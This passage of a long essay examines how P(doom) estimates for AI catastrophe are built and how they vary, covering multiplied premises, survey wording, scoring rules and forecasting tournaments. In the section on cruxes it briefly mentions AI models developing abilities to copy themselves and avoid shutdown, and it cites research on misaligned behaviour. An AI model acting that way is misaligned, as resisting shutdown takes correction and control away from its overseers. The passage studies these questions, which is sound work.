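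Carlsmith called the 5% estimate "highly-unstable" and in May 2022, about a year after publishing it, raised it to more than 10%. Adding eight percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises and three to that of the last would produce a change that large. The estimate also covers only one danger. Carlsmith says AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways, so a complete P(doom) should be higher.

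### Related steps and missing steps

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to 1/64, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that the estimate had been much too low.

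Silver's most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent. Suppose there was a 25% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and that otherwise his chance at each stage was 37%. His chance of passing the first stage is still about 50%. But anyone who saw him pass five stages would be nearly sure that he was strong, and should give him an 88% chance of passing the sixth. His overall chance of passing all six is 13%, about eight times the result of multiplying six 50% chances together.

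The answer from Silver's method also depends on how many stages he divided the campaign into. At 50% per stage, three stages would have given Trump a 12.5% chance and ten stages 0.1%. Splitting a stage in two should not change the overall probability, because the smaller stages should have correspondingly higher probabilities. But people may be reluctant to assign a probability as high as 97% to one stage after another.

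Carlsmith's formula avoids this mistake if whoever fills it in assumes the earlier premises at each step, but that isn't easy. By the fifth premise, they have to imagine that safe systems were much harder to build than unsafe ones, that companies used unsafe ones anyway, and that these have already done a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world have been careless or unlucky so far, which is a reason to expect them to fail again, but so much damage might also have frightened their governments into acting.

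Leaving out a step can also make the total too high. The risk of extinction from an asteroid depends on whether one is on course to hit us, whether we fail to deflect it, and whether the impact leaves no survivors. Someone who forgets about deflection will overestimate the risk. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that superintelligent AI will be built and a 50% chance that it will have goals opposed to ours, and concludes that P(doom) is 40%. If the AI must also get an opportunity to seize power, and people must then fail to stop it, and each has a 50% chance of happening, the total falls to 10%.

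### How uncertainty multiplies

Someone might include every step and condition each one on the earlier steps, but still not know the right probability for each. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, independently of the others. The average for each step is 60%, but the true probability of the catastrophe depends on how many steps are at 90%.

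| Steps at 90% | Risk of catastrophe | Chance that this is the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 31% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 23% |
| 5 | 18% | 9% |
| 6 | 53% | 2% |

If a model multiplies six probabilities, each uncertain by a factor of three, the product is uncertain by a factor of 729. The errors multiply, so a few in the same direction produce a very large error in the total. As titotal points out, a product of many values with independent errors tends towards a *lognormal distribution*, in which the results range over several orders of magnitude.

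Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* accounts for this spread by using a distribution of possible risks. Its headline estimate, 1.6%, is a *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. If one person gives doom odds of 1 to 1 and another gives 1 to 100, the geometric mean is 1 to 10, or about 9%, while the ordinary average of their probabilities is about 25%.

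In the table above, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a risk of 2.0%, and the ordinary average risk is 4.7%. If the table describes one person's uncertainty about the true risk, their credence should be the ordinary average, just as someone split evenly between 2% and 18% should settle on 10%. More than half of the 4.7% comes from the two bottom rows, even though there is only an 11% chance that either is correct. A figure like 1.6% can therefore describe the middle of a distribution well and still understate how worried a person with that distribution should be.

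Bates thinks the distribution matters more than the choice of average, since any single figure hides useful information. One reader doubted that we can treat a distribution of probabilities like a distribution of ordinary quantities, such as heights. The shape of the distribution is also hard to justify. If the six steps in the example were either all at 30% or all at 90%, the average risk would rise from 4.7% to 27%, even though our uncertainty about each step would be the same.

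### From 3.38% to 17.42%

Robins's estimates show how changing a model's structure can change its result. He started with Shapira's list of 11 claims that could each be a reason not to expect doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon". He gave probabilities to most of them and combined these in a flowchart to get what he called his inside view. He then multiplied the result by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters expect humanity to be fine, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried.

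His overall figure for 2025 is sometimes given as 2.76% and sometimes as 3.38%, because the two figures come from successive versions of the same article. When he posted it on 12 June 2025, his inside view was 30.6%, and the three multipliers reduced it to 2.76%. He then read research by Anthropic on misaligned behaviour in AI models and cut his probability that AI would be aligned with human interests by default from 40% to 15%. In the version of 23 June, his inside view was 37.5% and his overall figure was 3.38%. During the debate with Shapira, he revised his multipliers and the overall figure rose to 8%.

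By August 2026 Robins was more confident that AGI would arrive by 2040 and less confident that intelligence leads to moral goodness, but more hopeful that people could stop a dangerous system in time. These changes raised his inside view only from 37.5% to 42.22%. He also abandoned the three multipliers. In their place he took a weighted average, with 40% of the weight on his inside view and 60% on the superforecasters' median of 0.88%:

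0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%.

We can separate the two changes by combining his old and new inside views with his old and new methods.

| | Inside view of 2025 (37.5%) | Inside view of 2026 (42.22%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three multipliers | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Weighted average | 15.5% | 17.4% |

If Robins had changed only his views about the 11 claims, his P(doom) would have risen by less than half a percentage point. Changing only his method would have raised it by 12 points. He changed his method partly because he could no longer say that insiders seemed unworried. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling on the US government to help slow AI development. But he also says that he should never have relied so heavily on insiders.

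Neither method has much to support it. Robins originally called his multipliers *Bayes factors*, but he multiplied the probability by them, whereas a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. It is the number of times more likely some evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Applying the same three numbers to the odds would have given him 5.1% in June 2025 instead of 3.38%. The 60% weight is largely arbitrary, as Robins himself says, and so is the decision to average the probabilities directly. If he had kept the weights but taken a geometric mean of the odds, as Bates did, his P(doom) in 2026 would have been 4.9%.

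The superforecasters' 0.88% also refers to a different event, the death of at least 10% of humanity by 2050. During the debate, Robins said that his 95% error bars would run from about one in a thousand to 80% or 90%, which would make the decimals in 17.42% meaningless.

The chance that a whole model is wrong can affect a risk estimate more than anything in the model. Suppose a carefully built model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, forecasters cannot use a model to estimate the probability that the same model is wrong, so those who allow for this have to guess.

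### What the steps are good for

Carlsmith mainly hoped to set out the arguments in a way that would help people debate them, and a list of steps can do this even if the total is unreliable. Before their debate, Shapira's P(doom) was about 50% and Robins's was about 3%, but when they went through the claims in order, they found that they largely agreed. Robins's inside view was 38%, and Shapira regards any answer between 10% and 90% as reasonable. Most of the gap between their estimates came from the three multipliers, especially how far each man was willing to defer to superforecasters and insiders.

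They did disagree about whether intelligence leads to moral goodness, which Robins thought 30% likely and Shapira 2%. Shapira pointed out that some very intelligent people are psychopaths. Robins said he could perhaps be argued down to 15%, the figure he uses in 2026. They could not have found this disagreement by comparing 3% with 50%.

Steps also make it easier to see what a piece of news should change. Someone who starts with Carlsmith's estimates and becomes certain of his first two premises should raise their total from 5.1% to 9.9%, if their other four estimates stay the same. After that, further evidence that powerful AI is coming should not change the total unless it also bears on whether people can control it. An expert who sees AI as a tool that its users can always switch off might accept the same two premises and put the fifth close to zero. Their total would then stay close to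 zero however quickly the technology advanced, and anyone who wanted to change their mind would have to argue about whether users can always switch AI off.

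## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Most people who give a P(doom) are answering someone who asked them for a number. They haven't multiplied the probabilities of six premises or chosen a reference class. Changing how the question is asked can change the same group's answer by a factor of more than half a million.

### One sample, two answers

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to give, as percentages, the probability that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and the probability that AI would cause this. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. The AI figure falls between those of the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and its AI experts (3%). In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, the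 institute's research director, recalls that he at first wondered whether the specialists had told the institute anything that random people on the internet couldn't have.

The institute went back to the same sample, but this time it first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in your lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

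| Event by 2100 | Median, as a percentage | Median, as "1 in X" after examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some summaries compare the 5% with the 1 in 30 million. titotal does this too, after quoting all four figures correctly. The two figures are for different events, and their ratio, 1.5 million, is twice the correct ratio for extinction from any cause.

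In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance means about 270. A government weighing costs and benefits would treat these as very different problems.

AI's share of the total risk hardly changed, from about 40% in the first survey to about half in the second, though the comparison is rough because medians from separate questions don't have to add up. The graduates seem to have had a fairly steady view of how AI compares with other dangers, but very little idea of how large any of them are.

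The second answers may be far too low. The typical lifespan of a mammal species suggests an extinction risk of about 1 in 13,000 between now and 2100, over a thousand times the graduates' 1 in 15 million. Humans are harder to wipe out than most mammals, since they live on every continent and can store food, but they have also built nuclear weapons. We can safely conclude only that at least one set of answers is wrong by several orders of magnitude.

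### Why the answers moved

The second survey changed the answer format and added examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested a way to separate them. Some people would see the examples of rare events but answer in percentages, while others would answer as "1 in X" after seeing only fairly common events, none rarer than the 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. The graduates had also answered once already, and someone who is asked again right after reading about lightning might reasonably suspect that the researchers thought their first answer was too high.

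*Anchoring* is people's tendency to keep an uncertain estimate close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In one experiment that titotal describes, people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after a roulette wheel had landed on a high number. The list of rare events could have anchored people's estimates in the same way. When the institute later removed the lowest probability from its list, several people chose the new lowest one. Karger suggests that they may have had no sense of the scale, or may only have wanted to say that the risk was very low.

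The first survey could also have anchored people, in the opposite direction. Percentages in everyday life nearly always lie between 1 and 100, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% or 2%. The same person, asked for "1 in X", may think of a lottery and write "1 in a million". According to Karger, a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and gave about 15%.

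The format can also make some answers awkward to write. As a percentage, 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, but warns that people can misread the "1 in X" form. Some think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. A graduate who made this mistake could have written a huge X to express alarm.

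A third possible cause is the habit of giving a few per cent to anything one knows nothing about, as the imaginary Ed did when he gave the Yellowstone volcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years. He could have caught the mistake without knowing any geology. A 5% chance every 50 years means roughly one eruption every thousand years, or about ten since the last ice age, and he would probably have heard of them. The scientific estimate of 1 in 14,000 means one every 700,000 years. Also, if Ed gave 5% to each of a hundred disasters he knew nothing about, he would have to expect about five of them in the next 50 years, which is absurd.

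This habit could explain why people who know little about AI give answers like 2% or 5%. It doesn't show that the real risk is lower, because nobody can do the same quick check for a technology that has never existed.

### The spread below 1%

A median can hide large disagreements among low estimates. Half of the superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% or less, and on an ordinary chart their answers form a single clump next to zero. titotal replotted the answers of all 88 on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold change. The highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. The 29 AI experts were closer together, and all but two gave estimates between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. But their estimates of the risk by 2030 ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion.

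Even these ranges leave out seven of the 163 tournament participants who gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Those seven, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. A logarithmic scale can't show zero, because repeatedly dividing by ten never reaches it. titotal plotted the zeros at 1 in a quadrillion so that they would appear on the chart, but left them out of the standard deviation, so the spread looks smaller than it is.

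How we treat an answer of zero can affect the combined estimate more than any other answer does. Suppose five people give 0, 1 in a million, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 2.2%, but the geometric mean is zero because one of the answers is zero. If we leave out the zero, the geometric mean of the other four is 0.1%. If we count it as 1 in a quadrillion instead, the geometric mean is about 1 in 250,000. The median of all five is 0.1% with either value for the zero.

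Taken literally, a zero also means that no evidence could change the person's mind, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting credence, and zero times anything is zero. Most people who gave that answer probably meant that the risk was too small to bother with. The same may be true of many of the tiny non-zero answers. Two forecasters who say 1 in a million and 1 in a billion might have the same view of the risk, and they would probably support the same policies. So I would not put much weight on the figure of eleven orders of magnitude. The gap between 0.1% and 10% is only two orders of magnitude, but it matters much more to a government.

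### Changing the event

Some changes of wording should change the answer, because they change what people are estimating. The simplest example is a change to the date in the question. The table shows median estimates from the 2022 tournament for human extinction caused by AI.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
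| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

A journalist could accurately write that the experts thought extinction was 200 times as likely as the superforecasters did, or eight times as likely.

People who disagree strongly about AI risk can give similar numbers if the question sets a late enough date and defines the risk broadly enough. In a later project that Karger describes, the institute brought together 22 people who were either very worried or very sceptical about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of at least half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Many of the sceptics apparently thought that disaster was possible, but unlikely to come this century.

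A milder definition can even reverse which group gives the higher estimate, experts or superforecasters. For its 2026 expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

An estimate that assumes AGI will be built, or that nobody outside the AI companies will intervene, should usually be higher than one that allows for other possibilities. People often leave out these assumptions when they repeat the number.

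### Four questions to AI researchers

Grace and colleagues varied the wording in their 2023 survey of AI researchers, so we can check whether experts' answers change when and only when they should. Each researcher received the last question in this table and one of the other three.

| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
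| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task is extremely bad, for example human extinction, assuming such machines exist | about 2,700 | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. The 2022 survey, in which about 150 people answered each question, had produced the same two medians, 5% and 10%. Naming a specific danger may make it easier to imagine.

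The effect is smaller than the medians suggest, though. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. Across the first three questions, the share of researchers who answered at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51%, and the median reaches 10% once that share passes half. The means differ by only about three percentage points.

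The mean answer to the last question was only 9%, against 16.2% for the first, though we would expect it to be higher. Extinction is surely an extremely bad outcome, and the last question assumed that powerful machines exist, which should make extinction more likely. Some researchers may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. The format may also have lowered the answers, since this question asked people to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, which would have reminded them of the good ones.

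Researchers were much less consistent about dates. Grace and colleagues asked some of them for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and others for the probability that this would happen within a given number of years. The answers should match, because someone who says there is a 50% chance by 2040 should say 50% when asked about 2040. But the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Researchers in the first survey in the series, in 2016, were inconsistent in the same way, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes that there is no clear guidance on which version gives more accurate predictions.

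The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the date should be close to the one for tasks. The researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after others about surgeons, truck drivers and other particular jobs. The 69-year gap is about five times the 13-year shift in the forecast for tasks between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

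That 13-year change is still informative, because the questions were the same in both years. Even the slower of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. A bias that affects both surveys equally mostly cancels out when we compare them. But if one poll asks about extinction in general and a later one asks about losing control of AI, the bias won't cancel, and a newspaper could report a rise in fear when nobody had changed their mind.

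Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024, which should add another year to compare. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results were coming soon.

### Are experts immune?

The result of the experiment on college graduates may not apply to the tournament's participants, because the graduates had probably never thought about the question before. Someone who has worked on AI risk for years already has an opinion, and superforecasters use probabilities all the time. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, gave both reasons for thinking that the wording affected the participants less than the public.

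The new format probably affected the experts and superforecasters less, but we don't know how much less. One commenter pointed out that an effect a hundred times smaller than a millionfold drop would still be enormous. If the new format cut the experts' answers by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000, the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 260,000. The two groups would then nearly agree, and few people would quote either figure as a reason to worry.

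Grace and colleagues offer some evidence against such a large effect among AI researchers. Those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities, so they seem unlikely to switch to radically lower ones after seeing a few more examples of rare events. I find this only moderately reassuring, because we can't tell from someone's high percentage what they would write if asked to complete "1 in".

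The agreement among the survey's first three questions has the same weakness, because all three asked for an ordinary probability and so can't show how a different format would change the answers. The questions about dates show that expertise in AI doesn't protect people from framing effects, but doubling a waiting time is a far smaller effect than changing a probability 600,000-fold. The evidence is consistent with experts' P(doom) falling by half in the new format or falling a thousandfold.

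We would learn a lot by giving half of a group of experts one format and half the other. When Rodriguez and Harris published their interview with Karger in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. It had begun a larger experiment on how to ask about unlikely events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from bee stings, where researchers can check which format produces the most accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats work better than others.

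Comparisons between the risks from AI and natural disasters need particular care because the figures for asteroids and volcanoes usually come from physical evidence, while those for AI are mostly percentages that people gave when asked. When a chart shows AI as thousands of times more dangerous than an asteroid, some of the difference may come from the format in which people were asked to answer.

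## Calibration, and why a good track record does not reach extinction forecasts

When two people give different probabilities, we can sometimes choose between them by checking how their earlier forecasts turned out. Superforecasters earned their title with such records, and people who think the danger from AI is small often cite these forecasters. A good record can make a number credible even if the forecaster can't explain it. But nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, so the superforecasters' low estimates deserve extra weight only if skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to this question.

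### How to grade a probability

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a probability forecast once we know the outcome. One example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

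The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it stays dry. Scores are never above zero, and higher scores are better.

Under both rules, forecasters expect their best score when they state their real credence. Suppose your credence in rain is 70%, but you are tempted to say 90% to sound decisive or 50% to avoid looking foolish. The table shows the average score you should expect from each answer.

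| What you say | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity |

Under the Brier and logarithmic scoring rules, you expect to score best by reporting your actual credence, whatever it is. If your credence is *q* and you say *p*, your expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower is better, and your forecast affects only the first term, which is smallest when p = q. Your expected logarithmic score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), where higher is better, and it is highest when p = q. Some rules that look just as reasonable don't have this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone with a 30% credence in rain would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%.

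The two scoring rules differ most over rare events. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it a one-in-a-million chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores barely differ, at 0.98 and almost exactly 1, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −13.8. Anyone who had said zero would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no performance on other questions could offset.

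Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this harsh penalty makes it rational for forecasters with only a rough idea of a risk to state the higher end of the range. That is true only in a limited sense. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is 90% likely to be 1 in 10,000 and 10% likely to be 10%. Under either rule they should state the average, about 1%, which is a hundred times the value they consider most likely. That is the correct credence for someone with those beliefs, though it may look like exaggeration. Saying 5% to be safe would make their expected score worse.

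Scoring rules are of little use for forecasts of extinction, since nobody would be left to calculate the scores if it happened. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave a 3% chance of extinction by then will get a Brier score of 0.0009, and one who gave 0.38% will get 0.00001, a negligible difference.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get round this problem with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they paid people for arguments that persuaded other participants, for correct forecasts of nearer events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and for guessing what other participants would forecast.

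In *reciprocal scoring*, forecasters earn money for accurately predicting other people's forecasts. Suppose two groups work separately on a question that nobody can settle before 2100, and each person earns more the closer they come to the other group's median. If they know only that the other group's members are careful, their best guess is whatever answer careful work leads to, so they have a reason to do that work. When researchers used this method to forecast the effects of Covid-19 policies, the results were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

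Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method depends on two assumptions, that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict one another. Both are doubtful for extinction from AI. A participant who knows that superforecasters tend to distrust dramatic predictions can guess that their median will be low without learning anything about AI. Guessing is even easier now that the 2022 medians for extinction from AI by 2100 have been published (0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts). In another such tournament, the safest strategy would be to start from those medians and adjust a little. The answers might then be closer together only because everyone had read the same results.

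The organisers had hoped discussion would bring the two groups' views together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

The groups agreed much more closely when they had past data to work from. They gave similar forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. For severe natural pandemics, Astral Codex Ten estimates from the historical record that the chance by 2100 would be about 20% if medicine had not improved. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, a twofold difference, while their forecasts of extinction from AI differed eightfold. They also disagreed about engineered pandemics and global nuclear war, which have no precedent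 either.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion had been too thin to change minds. There were 59 questions, and the organisers encouraged people to spread their attention over many of them. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had disappointed before. McCluskey's main success in countering this scepticism was with a participant who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. After McCluskey recommended Judea Pearl's work on the mathematics of causation, the participant began to think the problem might be solvable.

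Scepticism about AI progress does not seem to fully explain the superforecasters' low estimates. When the organisers asked them after the tournament to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median for extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%, a third of the experts' figure. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most didn't.

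Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, and wondered whether people with such views should give them up because of the tournament. He lowered his estimate to 20–25%, still well above either group's median, and joked that he was following the example of the superforecasters and experts, who had refused to defer to each other.

### Who turned out to be right

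By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. (The higher total probably counts each date in a question separately.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results and shows that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
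|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. On these questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields,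 which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

The educated members of the public whom the institute also tested scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 3rd and the 50th percentile. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even this did not beat the trend rule. Simple rules do well when most questions concern slow changes or unlikely events that don't happen, so someone who always forecast no change would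 have an excellent record on extinction for as long as it had not occurred.

The experts' better forecasts of AI progress give us little reason to prefer their 3% for extinction. If we divide the experts' probability for each of the four AI outcomes by the superforecasters' and multiply the ratios, the outcomes were about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts. That figure is much too high because the outcomes weren't independent. Language models improved faster than either group expected, which affected all four questions. For the olympiad alone, the ratio is 3.7. More importantly, the outcomes concern how fast AI improves, not whether it will kill us. A superforecaster who learned from them that AGI was certain to arrive by 2070 could still put extinction at 1%.

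The institute also tested whether more accurate forecasters held different views of the long-run risks. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, so listening only to the most accurate quarter of participants would have given you no consistent reason to raise or lower your P(doom).

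This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to predicting extinction. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, and participants' scores may not have differed enough to reveal a modest link. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters thought 1% likely and the experts 9%. For now, there is little to check forecasts against, even on the question of when AGI will arrive. A report on that question from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

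### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

The tournament may have had too many questions and too little time for each. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people and AI as the only subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended these experts.

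The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, but it defined "existential catastrophe" more narrowly than most people do. Apart from extinction, it counted only a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. It would not count a future in which people lived comfortably under machines that no human could overrule.

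People quote the results differently because some use the figures from the start and others use those from the end. The Forecasting Research Institute gives both.

| Median estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts | 25% | 20% |

The gap closed slightly, but not necessarily because of the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The rest of the gap remained even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

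Much of the work went into looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's minds. Most of these had to have an answer by 2030. The institute illustrates a fairly good crux with someone whose P(doom) is 25% and who thinks the answer has a 20% chance of being yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two is 25%, as it should be, since otherwise they ought to change their estimate today.

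One of the best cruxes the participants identified was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said such a demonstration would affect them more than theoretical arguments did. The concerned experts would be reassured if years passed without one. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, leaving about 95% of the disagreement in 2030.

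Apart from this question, the two sides mostly had different cruxes. The concerned experts' best cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Evidence that settled one side's doubts might therefore not change the other side's view. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of AI progress, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes. Both sides already thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100.

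The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned experts started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and they put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. A forecaster with either outlook could build an excellent record between now and 2030.

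Both groups did find one other question highly informative: whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something. That is reasonable if the peers have looked at new evidence themselves. But if the peers are also reacting to one another, a whole group could change its estimate on very little evidence.

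### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an arithmetic argument that a track record doesn't help with extinction forecasts. Suppose one forecaster says that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and another says one in a million. The first may have the better overall record. But that forecaster might predict everyday events such as elections well and still greatly overestimate the chances of all rare events, which would barely hurt the score.

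Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%. So if an event has a one-in-a-million chance, F says one in a million and G says 1%. F is better by construction, but they estimate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that F had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration in practice.

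We can check these figures. Let ε be G's minimum, 0.01. On a question with a true probability *p* below ε, F's Brier score is better by (ε − p)² on average. F has no advantage on the other 99% of questions, so the average over all questions is ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. With the logarithmic score it is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. Luck makes single scores vary far more than this, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 for the Brier score and 0.5 for the logarithmic one. The number of forecasts that each of them needs is

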